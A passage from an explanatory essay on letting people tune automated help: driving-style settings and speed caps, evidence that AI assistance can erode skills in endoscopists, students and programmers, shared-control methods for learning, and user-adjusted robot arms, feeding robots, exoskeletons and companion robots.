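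Faster settings also make it harder for drivers to provide the supervision that carmakers and regulators rely on. A driver who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and take over travels 33 meters in that time at 60 km/h and 67 meters at 120 km/h. An aggressive profile therefore raises the harm from an error and gives the driver less room to prevent it.

### A mandatory setting or a personal one

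Philosophers and lawyers have argued about who should choose a car's settings, but mostly for the rare crash that a fully self-driving car can't avoid. Suppose the car must either hit a wall, endangering its occupant, or swerve and endanger someone else. Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, argue that the law should require everyone to use the one setting that minimizes total harm. Their main argument is that free choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and all end up worse off.

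The table below illustrates the argument with invented yearly risks of death per million people. Each driver chooses either a car that minimizes total harm or one that protects its occupant first.

| Your car | Your risk if others minimize total harm | Your risk if others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes total harm | 2 | 5 |
| Protects you first | 1 | 4 |

A car that protects you first lowers your risk from 2 to 1 if others choose harm-minimizing cars, and from 5 to 4 if they don't. Everyone has the same incentive, but if all act on it, each faces a risk of 4 instead of 2. Even someone who would gladly accept a harm-minimizing car has no assurance that others will do the same, and may end up with a risk of 5. A mandatory setting provides that assurance. Gogoll and Müller can therefore defend it as something self-interested people would agree to, which is more persuasive in a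 society that disagrees about ethics than asking everyone to accept one moral theory.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) take the other side in *The Ethical Knob*. They imagine a knob that the passenger can turn from altruist, which favors other people, through impartial, to egoist, which favors the passenger. The manufacturer would have to provide the knob and make sure the car follows the setting, but the passenger would choose it.

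Their case is largely about responsibility. The law in many countries excuses a person who, in an emergency, saves their own life at another's expense. It is much less clear that it would excuse a company that had decided years earlier that its cars should sacrifice pedestrians to save customers. With the knob, someone whose own life is at stake makes the decision and is responsible for it.

The prisoner's dilemma is a serious problem for the knob. If most people turned it to egoist, the freedom to choose would leave them all at greater risk. The knob's defenders could reply that people aren't so selfish, or that the law could limit how far drivers can turn it. Defenders who give the second reply concede part of the case for a mandatory setting.

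### From unavoidable crashes to everyday speed

Most drivers will never face an unavoidable choice between two victims, but their cars choose a speed and a following distance at every moment. To see whether the dilemma carries over, compare a faster setting with a slower one. Let *b* be what the faster setting is worth to the driver, mainly in time saved. Let *c* be its cost to the same driver in risk and discomfort, and *e* the extra risk it puts on other people. If drivers are all alike, each one imposes *e* on others and receives about *e* in return. There are then three possibilities:

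- If *b* is less than *c*, drivers choose the slower setting without being told to.
- If *b* is more than *c* but less than *c* + *e*, each driver gains by going faster and all of them lose when everyone does. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- If *b* is more than *c* + *e*, the faster setting is better for everyone, as it might be on an empty motorway.

In an unavoidable crash, a selfish setting protects the person who chooses it. A fast setting endangers that person too, so *c* is larger and the temptation to choose it is weaker. Basu's participants, who mostly liked a cautious car when they were passengers, may often have felt little of that temptation, and a mandatory slow setting would add little for them. A person who is late for work may well be tempted. The dilemma therefore exists for speed, but only for some drivers on some trips, so it is a weaker reason to impose a single style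 on everyone.

Following distance may be closer to the original dilemma. When a driver leaves a generous gap on a busy road, another car often moves into it, and the driver has to drop back again. The more aggressive the other drivers are, the less a driver gains from being considerate.

The argument doesn't work for people on foot, because it assumes that everyone who suffers from other people's settings also benefits from their own. A child or an adult who never drives receives *e* and gets no *b*. A limit that protects them has to rest on the ordinary rule that people may not put others in serious danger for their own convenience, which is a stronger reason for a limit than a bargain among drivers.

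Contissa's legal argument doesn't apply well to speeding, because being late isn't an emergency and no court would excuse a driver for endangering a pedestrian to save a minute. The link between choice and responsibility applies better. If drivers must answer for the car's speed, they should be able to set it precisely. If Tesla wants its profiles to determine the speed instead, it should accept some of the liability, as suggested by the owner who wanted the company to pay the speeding tickets.

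Speed limits already combine a mandatory setting with personal choice, since drivers may choose their speed below the limit. A car that adapts to its driver could work the same way, with the law and the manufacturer fixing the limits that protect other people and the driver choosing within them. This doesn't settle how to handle conflicting preferences in general, but much of what people care about here, such as smooth braking, gentle cornering and few lane changes, has little or no downside for others.

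In Porsche's system, this would take one extra step after the averaging:

new speed = the smaller of the learned speed and the legal limit

A driver who wanted to go faster would have to press the accelerator each time, which would make it clear that the driver had decided to speed. Schwager and colleagues did not test such a cap, so it is unknown how much of the gain in satisfaction came from speeds above the limit, though some of it surely had other sources. One driver in their earlier road study kept pressing the accelerator as the car slowed for a lower limit, and said afterwards that they would have preferred to brake later and more smoothly. A car can do much of that and still reach the sign at the legal speed.

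Following distance needs a similar floor, but the developer often has to choose the figure because traffic laws often require a safe distance without specifying one. Wang's time-to-collision threshold could serve as the floor if it stayed the same for every style. In both versions of their model, the threshold changed with the user's instruction, so when a user was in a hurry, the safety margin also shrank for everyone else.

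The strongest practical objection to a cap is that the car may have the limit wrong. If it caps its speed at 60 where the limit is 80, it will go too slowly and irritate the traffic behind, though the driver can press the accelerator to speed up. The cap won't prevent speeding if the car takes a 60 limit for 80. The driver then needs a quick way to tell the car to go no faster than 60, which Tesla drivers could do with the setting the company removed.

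## Help that leaves people able to do the task themselves

A driver supervising a partly automated car must be able to drive well when the system makes a mistake, but the system does most of the driving that would keep the driver in practice. The amount of help someone prefers today may leave them less able to do the task next year.

Help can leave people less skilled in two ways. Experts may lose an ability, which is skill atrophy in the strict sense, and learners may never acquire it. Researchers have much better evidence about learners, because an experimenter can teach a new skill in an hour but may have to wait months for an expert to get worse.

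### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 but switched it off on some days. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%).

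The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the season or a longer-term trend could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised against blaming AI alone.

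Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 28 years of experience on average, so they were unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help. The result for the patient is the same, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which they could do without a laboratory confirming the type of polyp.

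| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, the gain almost disappeared. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

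The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's margin of error covers any result between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. More hopefully, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six endoscopists. It is still unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

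### Students and programmers learning something new

The evidence about learners comes from randomized experiments. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two maths tutors built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The plain tutor worked much like ChatGPT. The guarded tutor was instructed to give hints instead of the answer, and teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

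In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on very similar problems without help. Some classes practised with the plain tutor, some with the guarded tutor and some with only their books and notes. The scores below are out of 100, and those for each tutor are the books-only average plus that tutor's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
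|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain tutor | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who had used the plain tutor scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had used only books. Students who had used the guarded tutor did more than twice as well as the books-only group in practice sessions, but neither better nor worse in the exam.

The plain tutor gave a correct answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for one. But its errors don't seem to have caused most of the harm, because students who used it did not do clearly worse in the exam on the topics where it made more mistakes. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, attributes the harm to students using the tutor as a "crutch". Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Practice scores counted towards their grades, so asking for the answer was a sensible way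 to gain marks.

Students with the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have missed both the harm of the plain tutor and the lack of benefit from the guarded tutor.

Adults show a similar but smaller effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, and took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, while the others solved 74%. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. That removed weak participants from the unaided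 group but not from the AI group, where the AI could solve the practice problems for them.

In the second experiment, people first took an unaided screening test. The gap was smaller this time but still statistically significant, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the final problems and those who had not solving 77%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems in both experiments, though the difference was significant only in the first. Most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI.

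In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

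Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged less than 40%, while another twelve who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it averaged 65% or more. The four who handed over everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but the seven who asked only about concepts took just 22 minutes.

In these comparisons, as in Liu's experiment, people chose how to use the AI, which weakens the evidence. People who ask for explanations may be keener learners whatever tool they use. In Liu's second experiment, the people who had AI available but said they never used it did best, solving 89% of the final problems.

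All these experiments tested people within minutes or hours of practice, so they don't show whether the effects last. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because people can leave an agent to work without stopping to think about what to ask. Some evidence also suggests an effect over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests, where AI is banned. The pattern fits the idea that AI hurts people who use it in place of practice, but the study is observational. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

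### Steering learners to where practice helps most

The guarded tutor withheld answers on every problem. A more selective approach would withhold help only where the learner could benefit from working without it. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for tasks in which a person and a machine share control. It builds on the usual formula for blending their control, in which α is the machine's share.

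The method borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks that they can do with help but not yet alone. To find such tasks, the software estimates the "learnability" of each situation *s*, such as a car's position and speed on a track:

φ(*s*) = expected result from *s* with help − expected result from *s* without help

The software rescales φ to run from 0 to 1. It is low on an easy straight, where a novice does about as well alone as with help, and in a skid that nobody could recover from, where help makes no difference. It is high on a bend that novices can get round with help but usually not alone.

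The software then considers several short paths that the car could take from where it is, and gives each path τ a score:

score(τ) = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (average φ along τ) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *R*(τ)

Here *R*(τ) is how well the path does on the task's own measure, such as speed. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> determine how much learning counts relative to performance, and the researchers set both to 0.5. The software takes the first action on the path with the highest score and then plans again.

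Suppose a wide line through a bend has an average φ of 0.8 and an *R* of 0.6, while the ideal racing line has an average φ of 0.3 and an *R* of 0.9. The wide line scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the racing line scores 0.6. The software would therefore steer the learner onto the wide line, even though it is slower.

Finally, the software reduces the machine's share of control where φ is high:

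new α = α × (1 − φ(*s*))

If α starts at 0.8 and φ is 0.75, the new α is 0.2. The learner then does most of the driving on the bend and can tell which results they caused.

A weakness of the measure is that a large gap between results with and without help may only mean that the machine is very good at something the learner is nowhere near ready for. The method also withdraws control where the machine makes the most difference, and in a real car that might be where withdrawing it is most dangerous. The *R* term in the score only partly offsets this.

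### What drivers learned in the simulator

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method in two driving-simulator experiments, each with 30 people, mostly university students. In one, people drove laps of a two-mile race track as fast as they could. In the other, they parked between two cars. Everyone did the task alone before and after practising. In each experiment, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary blending at an α of 0.8, and ten without help.

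| Measure | New method compared with blending | New method compared with unaided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in unaided lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Gain in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger, but not significantly | Larger |
| Collisions while practising laps | Similarly few | Fewer than half as many |
| Gain in parking from an unfamiliar angle | Up to 7 times as large | Larger |
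| Collisions while practising parking | More | Fewer than 60% as many |

People generally gained much more skill with the new method than with blending, and had far fewer crashes than when practising alone. But people who practised alone improved their lap times most, and people who practised parking with ordinary blending had the fewest collisions. When people parked from the angle they had practised, the new method's advantage was mostly not statistically significant.

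The multiples may also make the gains sound larger than they are. If people who practise with blending barely improve, even a modest gain will be several times as large as theirs. Only ten people practised with each method, and they took the final tests in the same session. Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to future work, so they have shown that their method helps people learn but not that it prevents skill atrophy over months or years.

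The software was also less personalized than it appears from the formulas. The researchers estimated φ beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed throughout the session. The software responded to the car's position and speed, so slower drivers got different guidance from faster ones, but it didn't track what each driver had learned.

Given these results, the best kind of practice depends on the learner. Someone who only wants a faster lap in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, should practise alone, but a person learning in a real car would have good reason to accept slower progress in return for half the collisions. A developer would need to know which kind of learner they are helping before choosing *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>.

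### A decision aid that chooses how to help

Other systems help people make decisions. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an aid that selects what help to show, if any, for each question. People had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an overweight cook who wants to become more flexible. The aid could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer a recommendation on request, or show nothing.

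The researchers first gave 142 people a random mixture of these kinds of help. From the results, the software learned which kind worked best in which circumstances. It took account of the topic, the person's earlier answers, whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the person's need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The training reward was

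reward = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without AI. With λ at 0, the aid cares only about accuracy now. With λ at 1, it cares only about learning.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the aid trained for accuracy beat one that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition got 77% of questions right with it, although the AI's recommendations were right only 73% of the time. This was largely because the aid withheld recommendations when they were wrong. But the researchers had given the software data on which recommendations were wrong, and a real system would not have that data, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

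The aid trained for learning was much less successful. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the aid trained for accuracy, but no more than with an aid that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. People high in need for cognition learned about the same amount with all three. In the second experiment, neither group learned significantly more with it than with any other aid.

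In the second experiment, the simpler change of showing explanations without recommendations helped people low in need for cognition learn more than showing both, but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that few of the kinds of help their aid could choose from reliably improve learning, which would limit how well the software could learn to help.

### Whether withholding help is paternalistic

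Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. A student who asks for an answer and gets a hint can fairly call the software paternalistic, since it could have given the answer. The student may have a deadline or have decided that the skill isn't worth the time. An adult who expects to always have a calculator can reasonably choose not to practise long division.

Liu and colleagues defend holding back by comparing AI systems with mentors, who know when not to help. But a good mentor knows the student and can explain the reason for refusing. An assistant with millions of users often can't tell a learner from someone who just needs the result. Its designer may also be wrong about what is good for the user. Bastani's guarded tutor did students no harm, but they would have learned as much from their books, so a student would have had good reason to resent its hints.

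A better defense of withholding help is that the learner chose the goal. Someone who signs up for a driving course wants to be able to drive alone, and may also want help on a difficult bend. Software that withholds help on the bend overrides that passing wish to serve the learner's reason for taking the course. This defense doesn't justify teaching people who never asked to learn.

Developers can also make the setting visible and let people change it. Anthropic points to the learning modes in its own Claude Code and in ChatGPT. People can turn these modes on when they want to understand something and turn them off again, so nobody's choice is overridden. In Buçinca's aid, λ could be a slider running from "get this right" to "teach me". Harvard's engineering school says the software works to maximize "a specified objective". The person using it is often well placed to specify that objective.

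A setting that people can change is also easy to abandon when the work gets hard. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had asked to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers with little reason to learn Trio, and a committed learner might do better. Still, if people can leave a learning mode with one click, many will probably do so when it is most useful.

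A small obstacle to using AI could help people keep a skill without removing their choice. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more often when it was easier to access. A learner could therefore ask the software in advance to require one attempt before it gives an answer, or to wait five minutes before it leaves learning mode. An obstacle that is harder to get around will protect the skill better, but it will also do more to override what the person wants at the time. Learners who set the obstacle themselves can decide how difficult to make it.

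Software could also occasionally test people without help, to show them what they can do alone. The students in Bastani's study misjudged how much they had learned, so their satisfaction with the tutor was not an informed preference. With such tests, those who still preferred answers to hints would at least know what they were giving up.

### Cases that consent does not cover

None of this justifies the guarded tutor for Bastani's students, who did not choose to study maths or choose their tutor, and could not see the instructions either tutor followed. Schools routinely override children's preferences because children are not yet good judges of what they will need. This openly paternalistic reasoning may well be right for a fifteen-year-old, but it is a poor argument for treating an adult the same way.

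At work, one person may set the pace while another loses the skill. A junior programmer on a tight deadline may be free to turn on a learning mode but not have time to use it. If the employer gains from the speed and the programmer later struggles to find another job, making the setting visible does little to protect the programmer. The employer would have to allow time for learning, as Anthropic suggests managers consider.

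Limiting automated help for doctors and pilots is usually not paternalistic, because it protects other people. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less, so they could still fly safely if it failed. Similarly, an endoscopist's wish to use AI all the time isn't enough to justify doing so, because patients would suffer if the endoscopist lost skill.

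But practice without AI can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure applied to their clinics, then for every hundred patients examined without AI to maintain a doctor's skills, about eight would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI. Those patients would be put at risk so that others were safer if the AI failed. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded procedures, if that worked as well. For experienced doctors, the evidence of a decline in skill is so far too weak to justify sending patients home with missed adenomas.

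Consent also means little if people can't tell what the machine is doing. Srivastava and colleagues warn that people who share control with a machine may be unable to distinguish their own inputs from its corrections. This is a reason to withdraw the help gradually, but the warning also applies to their own method, because a driver might not notice being steered onto a slower line for the sake of practice. Showing drivers how much control the machine currently has, and why it is steering them onto a slower line, would let them object.

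Some people want help that stays the same over time. The case for reducing help assumes that the person could learn to do the task alone and would value being able to. A stroke patient using a rehabilitation device may want to regain that ability, while someone with a permanent impairment may want help eating dinner without being trained to do it alone.

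## Robot arms, exoskeletons and companion robots

People who can't lift a fork need help eating every day, usually from another person. A caregiver is generally faster than today's feeding robots, but a robot can let them eat without someone else holding the fork. A metric such as minutes per meal doesn't measure this benefit.

### Manual and automatic control of a robot arm

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports an early comparison of manual and automatic control. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm designed for wheelchairs to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, practicing for an hour or two a week over three weeks. The manual group moved and rotated the gripper with separate commands. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera view, and the arm moved to the object and grasped it.

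By the end, the groups took about the same time, because the manual users had improved with practice. The automatic mode still required much less effort, but its users were no more satisfied. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier paper on the same project, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues report average scores of 2.19 for the manual group and 2.00 for the automatic group, on a scale from −3 to 3 for the device's effect on users' lives.

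The scores don't support that paper's conclusion that users perceived manual control to be better. The gap between the groups is small compared with the differences between individuals, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each person also used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two and form a preference.

More interestingly, the paper found that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were much less satisfied. The correlation was −0.9, compared with only −0.3 in the manual group. People may forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's, though with ten participants this is only a hypothesis.

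### Asking for more or less help

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let people tune a robot arm's assistance themselves. The arm blended the person's joystick commands with its own, and the usual weight α set the machine's share of control.

In this system, α depended on how confident the software was about which object the person wanted. Its confidence rose when the person's commands agreed with its own plan and when the gripper was close to the object. Below a first threshold of confidence, the person had full control. Above it, α increased steadily until confidence reached a second threshold, and then stayed at a maximum. Tuning changed the two thresholds and the maximum:

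1. The person tried the arm with no assistance and then at three preset levels.
2. Starting from the middle level, the person asked for a change, such as "more" or "little less".
3. An operator adjusted the settings. "More" raised the maximum α by 0.1 and lowered both thresholds, so the robot also began to help at lower confidence. "Little more" raised the maximum by half as much.
4. If the person reversed direction, the operator halved the size of the change, to avoid swinging back and forth.
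5. The person did the task with the new settings, then asked for another change or stopped.

If the maximum α is 0.5 and the person asks for more help, it rises to 0.6. If the person then asks for less, it falls by only 0.05, to 0.55. Tuning took 10 minutes on average and never more than 15.

Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tuned the arm for two tasks: reaching for a mug or a box, and moving a spoon into position to scoop from a bowl. A joystick can't control all of an arm's movements at once, so participants had to switch it between modes. The researchers timed them and counted the switches.

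In 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning, people were slower with their chosen setting than with maximum assistance, by at least one standard error. Gopinath and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't simply trying to finish quickly. But each person did only three trials per setting. If the two settings were equally fast, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly five to eight rounds.

The changes people made between tasks are better evidence. Those without injuries reduced the assistance for their second task, although their performance got worse. Those with spinal cord injuries asked for more assistance and got faster. So some people seem to give up speed for control, but in this experiment they were the ones who didn't need the arm. A developer who tested an assistive robot only on able-bodied volunteers might set its default assistance too low for its actual users.

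Asking for "more" or "less" works when there is one thing to adjust. For a robot's style, *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets users click a point on a map of styles learned from demonstrations. The chosen style applies to every task, so an arm that keeps its distance when pouring coffee also does so when handing over the cup. People in two user studies preferred this to the alternatives, especially after practice. It would suit someone less well if they wanted slow pouring and fast delivery, and Zepf and colleagues' survey of in-car functions suggests that many people's preferences do vary in this way.

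### Robots that feed people

Feeding someone is harder to automate than fetching a mug, because the fork can hit the person's face if the robot makes a mistake. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with impaired mobility in a laboratory. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, when it should approach and at what angle it should enter the mouth. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of those decisions. Participants tried these three versions both with and without a deliberate error. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the robot.

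The ratings showed no significant preference for any level of autonomy, but with only ten people, the study could have missed one. The six with the most severe impairments rated the robot significantly higher on control, effort and usefulness than the other four did. One of the six, who was paralysed from the top of the neck down, wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed.

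Full manual control would have been too slow to be practical. One participant, who had access to a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. Trials in the experiment took a minute and a half. So even with "low autonomy", the robot did nearly all of the moving and left the person a few choices.

People preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone, but most of their ratings favored a web page when they ate with someone else. Some found that voice commands interrupted the conversation.

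### Trials in people's homes

Some of the same researchers later took a feeding robot out of the laboratory. In Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues' *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, a man with quadriplegia ate ten meals with it at home over five days. He had helped design the robot and is an author of the paper, so he was more committed than an ordinary customer would be.

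He changed the robot's settings constantly. Before each meal he checked the positions where the arm would pause, and moved them to suit the plate, his laptop and whether he was in bed or in his wheelchair. When poor lighting made the robot unreliable at finding his face, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many commands, so he tried something the researchers had not thought of and moved the arm's resting position so that a single rotation of one joint would bring the fork to his lips.

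He didn't want control of everything. When they showed him how he might describe the room's obstacles to the software, he told them to "totally automate that".

In an earlier test of the same robot on a university campus, six people took between one and nearly two and a half minutes for a typical bite. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds. The man in the home trial accepted the delay because he sometimes disliked the way other people fed him. With the robot, he said, "I'm not going to be frustrated while I eat". He enjoyed it most at dinner and less at breakfast, and would not have used it for every meal.

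For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want to adjust in a feeding robot. They wanted it to behave differently when they were watching television and when they were with other people. They also expected to want different controls as their energy fell during the day or their illness progressed, so setting the robot up once would not have been enough.

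The researchers therefore built a robot whose users can ask for changes in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into edits to the robot's instructions, and the software permits only certain kinds of edit and checks that they are safe. Two people each tried the robot at home for three meals. One, who has multiple sclerosis, preferred the arm to retract after each bite so they could see a dinner companion. The other, who can barely move their head, preferred to signal for a bite by holding their mouth open for a long time, because talking would have set off the usual open-mouth signal. Both said they had more control over their meals than with a human caregiver, though both also co-wrote the paper.

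The home trials suggest rethinking the earlier experiments, in which Kim and Gopinath looked for the level of assistance that suits a person. Users in the home trials wanted several levels and a quick way to switch between them, sometimes within one mouthful.

More automation can also make people feel more in control, if it responds to them. *WAFFLE* (2025) used wearable sensors to estimate when someone was ready for a robot to feed them the next bite. In one phase, 15 people compared this with a robot that fed them at fixed intervals and one that waited for an open mouth. The sensor-based timing received 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company. When eating in company, people also felt more in control with the sensors than with fixed intervals, even though the software chose the moment in both cases.

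Two trials from 2026 tested robots that move around the home. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm. Its user reported less mental demand and effort when the robot moved into position by itself. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), Yang, Hodgson and colleagues worked for twelve days with a man who could not move his hands. Sensors in fabric sleeves picked up the faint muscle signals remaining in his forearms, which he used to steer a wheeled robot. He could also name an object aloud, and the robot would line itself up with it. His tasks included positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

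Such fitting takes a lot of work. The researchers chose gestures to match the signals this man could produce, and they retrained the software a median of twice a day, usually because a sleeve had slipped or the contact with his skin had changed. In the feeding trial, researchers set up the robot, cut the food and monitored the software. None of these trials shows whether people's preferences change when they have to manage without an engineer in the house.

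### Exoskeletons that the wearer adjusts

An ankle exoskeleton pushes the foot as the wearer steps, and small changes in the strength or timing of the push can make it feel helpful or awkward. In *The Role of User Preference in the Customized Control of Robotic Exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let 24 people without disabilities adjust both settings while they walked. The wearers did this by feel, without seeing their numerical values.

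People wearing an exoskeleton settled on a setting in under two minutes on average and chose similar settings when they repeated the task. The preferred strength varied more than twofold between people. Those with technical knowledge of exoskeletons preferred a stronger push than newcomers, who wanted more as they got used to the device. Robohub's *Exoskeletons with personalize your own settings* adds that height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on people's preferences.

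Engineers more often tune exoskeletons to save energy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance during Walking* (Zhang, Fiers and colleagues, 2017), eleven people walked in breathing masks while software tried 32 settings for two minutes each. With the best settings, people used about 24% less energy than when they wore the device and it gave no push.

These experiments don't show how much of that saving people would lose by choosing their own settings. Ingraham and colleagues had not measured it, and one of the researchers told Michigan Engineering (2022) that how preferences affect energy was among the next questions. The two teams used different devices, so their settings can't simply be compared. A fair test would measure the same person's breathing at the setting they like and at the one that saves the most energy.

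An exoskeleton wearer may have good reason to choose a setting other than the one that saves the most energy. A strong push might save energy but make the wearer feel unsteady, and someone walking to the shops may care more about not falling. Saving energy would matter more to someone who is exhausted before they arrive.

Some people may find it hard to adjust two controls at once. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes another method from the University of Michigan, in which wearers say which of two assistance profiles they prefer and then get another to compare. They only have to answer one simple question at a time.

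### What companion robots can adapt

Companion robots for older people mostly offer conversation, comfort or reminders. PARO, a Japanese robot that looks like a baby seal, moves and makes seal noises when someone strokes or talks to it. Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, a talking tabletop device with a screen, starts conversations, suggests activities and reminds people to take medicine.

One setting for a companion robot is how often it starts a conversation. Someone who lives alone may welcome a question every hour, while a neighbor with a busy social life would soon unplug the robot. Another setting is what the robot stores about its user. To avoid asking after a user's late husband, it has to store the fact that he died. A third is how far the robot goes when something needs doing. If the user forgets a pill, it could stay silent, give a reminder or tell a relative.

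PARO adapts in a simpler way. It can learn a new name, and it tends to repeat actions that led someone to stroke it and avoid those that led someone to hit it. The user can shape its behavior without understanding a menu, which is useful for people with dementia.

### Trials with older people

Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand to sessions with PARO or to other activities. Over twelve weeks, loneliness fell in the PARO group compared with the others. This is encouraging, but the PARO sessions were held in groups, and some of the benefit may have come from having something to talk about with other people.

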